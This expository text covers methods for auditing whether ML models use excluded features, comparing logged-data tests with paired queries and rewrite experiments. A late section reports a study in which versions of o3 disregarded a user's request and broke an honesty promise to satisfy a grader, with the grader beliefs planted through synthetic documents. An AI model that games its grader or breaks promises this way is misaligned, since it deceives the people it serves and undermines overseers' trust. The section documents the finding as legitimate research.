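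The label determines every recorded fact about a version, so using both in a search breaks faithfulness, just as a deterministic score does. Günther and colleagues therefore test the recorded facts without the label first, then add the label. If the company launched the new version only in a region where all applicants belong to group 1, the label may also determine group, and positivity fails.

An auditor who doesn't know when the updates happened can use the month as a label instead and test whether the output depends on the month given all the logged inputs. If the model is deterministic, the earlier check for identical applications with different outputs can also reveal updates. Finer labels such as the day are risky because they can leave few records under each label. In simulations by Günther and colleagues, false positives persisted when each dataset had only a few records, no matter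 how many datasets they added.

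## Checking logged-data verdicts against experiments on the model

An auditor with query access can change the excluded feature in a case, keep every other input the same and compare the two outputs. This experiment follows the definition of direct influence. A hidden common cause can't produce a false alarm, because the auditor sets the feature. The experiment doesn't require positivity either, because the auditor can submit combinations that no real applicant has, such as a woman whose title is "Mr".

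### Paired queries

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call two inputs that differ only in the feature under test a responsive pair if the model gives them different outputs. The simplest audit looks for such pairs at random:

1. Draw a case at random from the population of interest.
2. Copy it and change the excluded feature, A, in the copy.
3. Submit both versions and record whether the outputs differ, and in which direction.
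4. Repeat with new cases.

If the model is deterministic, one responsive pair proves direct influence. If no pair is responsive, the conclusion depends on how many pairs the auditor tried. Suppose changing A would alter 1% of outputs. Then n random pairs all miss the influence with probability 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The auditor therefore needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries, to find the influence with 95% probability. For rare influences, the number of pairs needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of outputs affected, so finding an influence on one output in a thousand takes 2,995 pairs.

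Logs are far less sensitive than paired inputs. The earlier comparison of approval rates needed nearly 80,000 applicants to have a good chance of detecting a one-point gap, because applicants differ in many other ways, while the inputs in a pair differ only in the feature being tested. Pairs also reveal influences that average out, such as the one in the exclusive-or fraud model, whose output would change in the first pair.

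Much of this advantage disappears if the outputs are partly random, as they usually are when a language model samples its words. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of high-income applicants at random, whatever their group. The two outputs in a pair will differ 32% of the time even though the model ignores group, so the auditor has to check whether the differences favour one group. If the model approved only 72% of high-income applicants in group 1, the auditor would need about 450 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, and a test on logged data would need about as many high-income applicants from each group. Pairing still rules out hidden common causes, but it no longer reduces the amount of data needed. If the auditor can make the model use the same random numbers for both queries, far fewer pairs are needed. Changing A would then alter perhaps 8% of outputs, and 36 pairs would have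 a 95% chance of including at least one change.

Yadav and colleagues show that a company's explanations can replace many queries. If the model is a linear classifier and the company returns the nearest input that would have received a different output, the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the model's weights. A's weight is therefore zero if A is the same in both inputs, and the auditor can check this with a single query. Other kinds of explanation help less. If the company returns a region around the input in which the output stays the same, the auditor may in the worst case learn nothing beyond the output. These guarantees assume that the company answers truthfully.

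### Proxies stay behind

Changing one field on a form does not change the fields that correlate with it. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a bank whose system infers from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's system treats the two as separate inputs. An auditor who edits the religion field therefore leaves the holidays unchanged, and the output may not change even if the system relies on the holidays.

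A real experiment on Google's ads had the same limitation. Chockler and Halpern describe how Datta and colleagues created simulated users and varied the gender listed on their Google Ad Settings page. Users listed as male saw ads promising large salaries more often. The experiment gave evidence of direct influence and needed no cooperation from Google. But the ads also depended on the web pages users visited, which can reveal gender, and changing the setting did not change those pages.

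Chockler and Halpern propose that a regulator combine queries with data on the bank's applicants. The bank would disclose its inputs and how it obtains them, and would ask the regulator to allow some of them, such as salary. The regulator would then check whether the remaining inputs carry information about A that the allowed ones do not. If w stands for values of some disallowed inputs and z for values of some allowed ones, the system passes if

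|P(A = a | z) − P(A = a | w, z)| / sd(A) < ε

for every combination with enough applicants, where sd is the standard deviation and ε is a tolerance that the regulator chooses. Suppose half of all applicants, and half of those in one salary band, belong to a religious minority. Among those in the band who celebrate a certain holiday, 95% do. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the score is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, which would fail under any sensible tolerance.

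The regulator has to check inputs in combination. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, equally many men and women own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men. Pet ownership then reveals something about gender only when combined with salary. A failed check shows only that the bank has a proxy for gender available. To find out whether the system uses it, the regulator can change the proxy in a paired query.

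*Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which paired queries and group comparisons disagree. A classifier predicts whether employees earn more than $50,000 from their race, education and suburb. For highly educated people, it predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B. Changing race never changes the prediction, so the paired comparison, which the paper calls a situation test, finds the classifier fair. But two of the three white employees live in suburb A and only one of the three Black employees does, so the predictions favour white employees over Black employees with the same education.

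Xu and colleagues blame collider bias, arguing that race and salary both affect where people live, so holding suburb fixed distorts the relationship between them. This is plausible for actual salaries but doesn't fit the classifier's predictions, since a predicted salary cannot affect the suburb someone has already entered. In the classifier, suburb is a proxy for race. The paired query correctly shows that race has no direct influence, but it cannot detect an indirect one.

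Their remedy is still useful for auditors who care about indirect influence. The regulator supplies a causal graph of the outcome, and the auditor holds fixed only the outcome's causes in that graph, such as education. Xu and colleagues prove that holding indirect causes fixed as well does no harm, but that the auditor must not hold fixed any effects of the outcome. They assume that the auditor has no representative sample but can use published statistics such as a census. If a census showed that two thirds of highly educated white people and one third of highly educated Black people lived in suburb A, the auditor could query the classifier once per suburb and weight the answers by these shares to calculate the gap between the two groups.

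### Small audit sets and guided searches

Xu and colleagues note that an audit agency often has only a few cases, which do not represent the population. If A influences 10% of outputs, an auditor who tests 20 random pairs has a 12% chance of missing the influence. If A influences 1% of outputs, that chance rises to 82%. A larger set doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. If a model uses A only to decide borderline applications and the auditor has written only clear ones, the model's outputs will match within every pair.

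The auditor can also search for responsive pairs instead of drawing cases at random. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different inputs, too many to try them all, so Du and Chen use a causal graph to guide the search. They learn the graph from the training data with LiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear effects, and pick the feature that the excluded feature affects most. If the excluded feature is age, this second feature might be marital status. Their method then looks for pairs that differ in these two features while it varies the rest. It improved the existing search program in 1,209 (93%) of 1,296 combinations of dataset, excluded feature, model, search program and fairness measure. It did better than choosing the second feature by correlation in 64% of combinations and about equally well in another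 34%.

However, when a pair differs in both age and marital status, an auditor cannot tell from the pair which of them changed the output. The looser definition may account for some of the extra pairs found. An auditor could keep the search but confirm each pair with a second query that changes only age. The number of pairs found is also a poor measure of how many real people the model treats differently, because the search targets inputs where differences are common.

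### Edits that could never occur

Some edits produce cases that do not exist. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, describe a bank that predicts defaults from facts including an applicant's expenses and cash flow. High expenses can cause negative cash flow, so an explanation that changes only cash flow can hide that expenses were the root of the problem. Strobel and colleagues look for the smallest sets of features whose change would alter a prediction, while other features either keep their actual values or follow a known causal graph. In a case study of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, treating the inputs as independent more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the causes reported that way were spurious under the assumed graph.

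A cause can be spurious in this sense and still directly influence the model. The paired query measures the model's response to an input, even an impossible one, but it is hard to decide whether the response to an impossible input matters. If every woman in the training data was "Ms", training did not constrain the model's output for a woman called "Mr". That output may be an accident, and no real applicant will ever receive it. To find out whether the model treats men and women differently in practice, the auditor should change sex and title together.

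### Restaurant reviews

Estimates from observed cases are meant to recover what a paired query measures. Khademi and Honavar, for example, weight the cases so that the feature under test no longer correlates with the other inputs, and then compare outputs. They assume the feature and the output have no hidden common cause, and they point out that observed data alone cannot confirm this. Anyone who has also run the model on edited inputs can compare the estimates with the actual effects.

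In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for this purpose. They started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became good, bad or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. This produced 15,089 texts. Five people then rated each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a review's overall rating and measured how each edit changed the predictions.

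They then tried to estimate these changes without using the edits. The table shows the average error for BERT, an early language model. The error is the distance between the estimated and actual changes in the probabilities of the possible ratings.

| Estimate | Error, five-star rating | Error, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Difference between average outputs | 0.82 | 0.51 |
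| Regression on all four aspects | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Another review with the desired aspects | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Holding the other aspects fixed, by regression or by matching, reduced the error in both tasks, and by much more in the simpler one. Matching was the best way to estimate the size of a change there, but it was worse than the plain difference at estimating the change's direction.

These errors are for individual reviews, and a matched review differs from the original in wording as well as in the edited aspect. An estimate of the average effect could be much more accurate. All four aspects also affected BERT's predictions, so the comparison cannot show how often an observational method would wrongly flag a feature that the model ignores.

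The edits also show how the model's ratings differ from those of human readers. Changing service from bad to good raised the readers' rating by 0.98 stars on average, but BERT's by 1.42. For food, the increases were almost the same, at 1.84 and 1.90 stars.

### Reward models and length

Reward models score a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train it. Many researchers believe that reward models give long responses higher scores regardless of quality. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of measuring how an attribute such as length affects the score. The naive method takes the average score of responses with the attribute and subtracts the average score of those without it. In the other method, the researchers ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite each response so that only the attribute changes.

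Rewriting tends to change other things as well, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, first to the opposite value of the attribute and then back, and compare the two rewrites. If y is a response with the attribute, R is its score, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites without and with the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

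Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so corrected typos no longer count as an effect of the attribute. This works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from everything else.

One test of the method used an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also corrected the typos and raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it back left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, would suggest that the initial vowel lowered the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became less accurate as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite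 estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to sentiment. They built 11 datasets of about 9,000 film reviews. In the first, half of the reviews of each sentiment were long, and in the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate rose steeply across the datasets, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

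The verdict from observed data is clearly false here, but the naive method that produced it is the weakest one available because it holds nothing fixed. An auditor could have avoided most of the error in every dataset but the last by comparing long and short reviews of the same sentiment. In the last dataset, positivity fails, so only an experiment can separate length from sentiment.

For leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The naive method also overstated how much one model, designed to reduce this bias, improved on an earlier model.

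The finding about length depends on what counts as a longer version of the same response. A rewriter can't lengthen a text without adding something, which may be useful or may be padding. Cutting a long answer and then expanding it again may also replace good details with weaker ones, and the side effects would then depend on the direction of the rewrite. Some attributes don't fit some texts. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reading a sample of the rewrites would reveal such failures. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

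### CVs

An auditor editing a CV to change an excluded feature can replace only the name, or can produce the CV that the person would have had as a member of another group. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *LIBERTy*. They wrote a causal graph in which facts such as race, gender and age affect education, work experience and ultimately an applicant's quality. GPT-4o turned each set of facts into a personal statement. To change an applicant's gender, they kept the random elements of the original, updated the facts that gender affects in the graph, and generated the statement again. They did the same for medical self-reports and for interviews with nurses about workplace violence.

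Matching on observed texts estimated the resulting changes in five models' outputs better than asking a language model to edit the text. The best matching method had an average error of 0.34 (zero is perfect), against 0.55 for the edits. Earlier researchers had found the opposite on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard for those reviews. In the new datasets, an edit also has to reproduce what the causal graph would have changed, and observed texts already contain those patterns.

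Matching was least accurate for GPT-4o, the model that most resembles a deployed one. Its error was 0.48 for GPT-4o, which received only instructions, and 0.16 for DeBERTa, a small network trained on the generated texts. The three facts that actually affected GPT-4o's CV ratings most were work experience, education and race. An auditor relying on the best of the matching methods would have listed education, work experience and age, and overlooked race.

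The next table shows how strongly each model responded to changes in the CV data. Each figure is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible ratings, so 0.4 means that 20 percentage points of probability moved from some ratings to others.

| Model | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (trained on the task) | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 |
| T5 (trained on the task) | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 |
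| Qwen-2.5 (trained on the task) | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.1 (instructions only) | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o (instructions only) | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 |
| Effect on the applicant's true quality in the simulation | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the lower figures for Llama and GPT-4o to training that discourages the use of demographic facts, but two of their other results make this doubtful. The same two models also responded less than the trained ones to symptoms such as headache and weakness, which no developer would want them to ignore. In the interviews about workplace violence, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other model, at 0.724 against a true effect of 0.484.

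None of these figures measures direct influence, since changing race in the graph also changes the applicant's education and experience. In the simulation, gender affects an applicant's quality only through facts like these, so a model that ignored gender should still respond to a change in gender. To isolate direct influence, an auditor could regenerate each statement with a different race or gender but the original education and experience. The difference between the two experiments would show how much of the response comes through those other facts.

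This comparison uses observed texts from a simulation, so it does not test whether logs from a deployed hiring model would lead to the right verdict. Bommasani and colleagues had such logs, but the models they studied scored gameplay, which has no race field to change.

### What a model believes its grader wants

Some influences on a language model are easy to put in a prompt. To test whether a user's stated opinion affects the answers, an auditor can submit the same question with opposite opinions attached. This is harder with logged data, because people with different opinions also tend to ask different questions and phrase them differently, so the auditor would rarely find two matching questions to compare. Auditors can also test the effect of hints by adding them to prompts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a hand-picked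 example in which a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt show that an automatic grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model disregarded the request in order to satisfy the grader.

Højmark and colleagues study a harder case, in which the excluded feature is not in the input. During training, a grader scores a model's outputs, and developers want the model to do what they intend even where the grader would reward something else. A model that aims for a high score and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Logs of such cases can't distinguish the two models, just as logs can't show which of two duplicate inputs a model uses, so an experiment is needed.

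Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a poor way to do this because the preference has to be invented and is often implausible, so the model may not believe it. The model may also recognise a test and choose the answer it expects the evaluators to want. Højmark and colleagues instead trained copies of the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos, that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because the model might imitate that behaviour.

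Changing one belief turned out to change others. When documents described only a single authority's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must share a preference that the documents attributed to EU law. This is the reverse of the problem with forms, where proxies stay behind. The researchers therefore gave the grader and a second authority opposite preferences, and swapped them in another copy of the model. If G is the grader, D the other authority and f a behaviour, the effect is

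R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f),

where R is how often the model shows the behaviour. They first checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right one on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking the promise.

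| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain the growth of the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. Comparing the two matching sets removes side effects that they share. Across 14 programming evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while comparisons between other authorities changed little, so it is less likely that the later version had merely become more responsive to any document.

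Transcripts gave weaker evidence on the same question. Two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. But a model can act on a belief without mentioning it, or mention a belief that does not affect its action.

### Combining logs and queries

Abraham, Reber, Toker and their colleagues all compared estimates from observed cases with experimental results. None of them ran a conditional independence test on a deployed model's logs and then checked the result by querying the model. An auditor with access to both the logs and the model could do this, and each method would make up for weaknesses in the other.

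The log can supply the cases for paired queries. If the auditor draws 299 logged applications at random, changes A in each and finds no change in the output, the 1% limit applies to the model's real applicants. If the model is deterministic, the log already contains one output from each pair. Real applications are also harder for a company to recognise as tests than invented ones.

The auditor should first resubmit some logged cases unchanged. If the model is deterministic and an output differs from the log, either the model is a different version or an input is missing from the log. If 299 randomly chosen cases all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the queried model reproduces at least 99% of the logged outputs. This check protects against a company answering the auditor's queries with a better-behaved model than the one it deploys.

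The auditor can then query the model to explain a gap in the log. Suppose approval rates differ by 12 percentage points between groups at the same recorded income. The auditor resubmits the applications with only the group changed, and the model's approval probability changes by 5 points for everyone. The direct influence of group accounts for 5 of the 12 points, and the other 7 must come from other inputs that differ between the groups. To find these, the auditor can check which inputs predict group at a given income and change them one at a time.

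If the log shows dependence but the queries show none, the likely explanation is a proxy, a missing input or staff overriding the model. If the queries show an influence but the log shows no dependence, the influence may be too rare to detect in the log, another effect may cancel it, or it may arise only for inputs that never occur in practice. Comparing real cases with the pairs of queries that produced different outputs helps to tell these last three explanations apart.

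Sometimes the log is the only evidence. The company may refuse queries, or it may have deleted the version of the model that made the disputed decisions. The edit an experiment needs may also be impossible to make. It is easy to paint over a hospital's mark on an X-ray, but there may be no way to remove the traces of a patient's age from a brain scan without changing anything else. An auditor also cannot learn from queries what an officer did with the model's score, or who applied. If the company refuses queries, the auditor can still ask it to run a fixed set of paired queries itself and return only the outputs, which reveals much less about the model than open access would.
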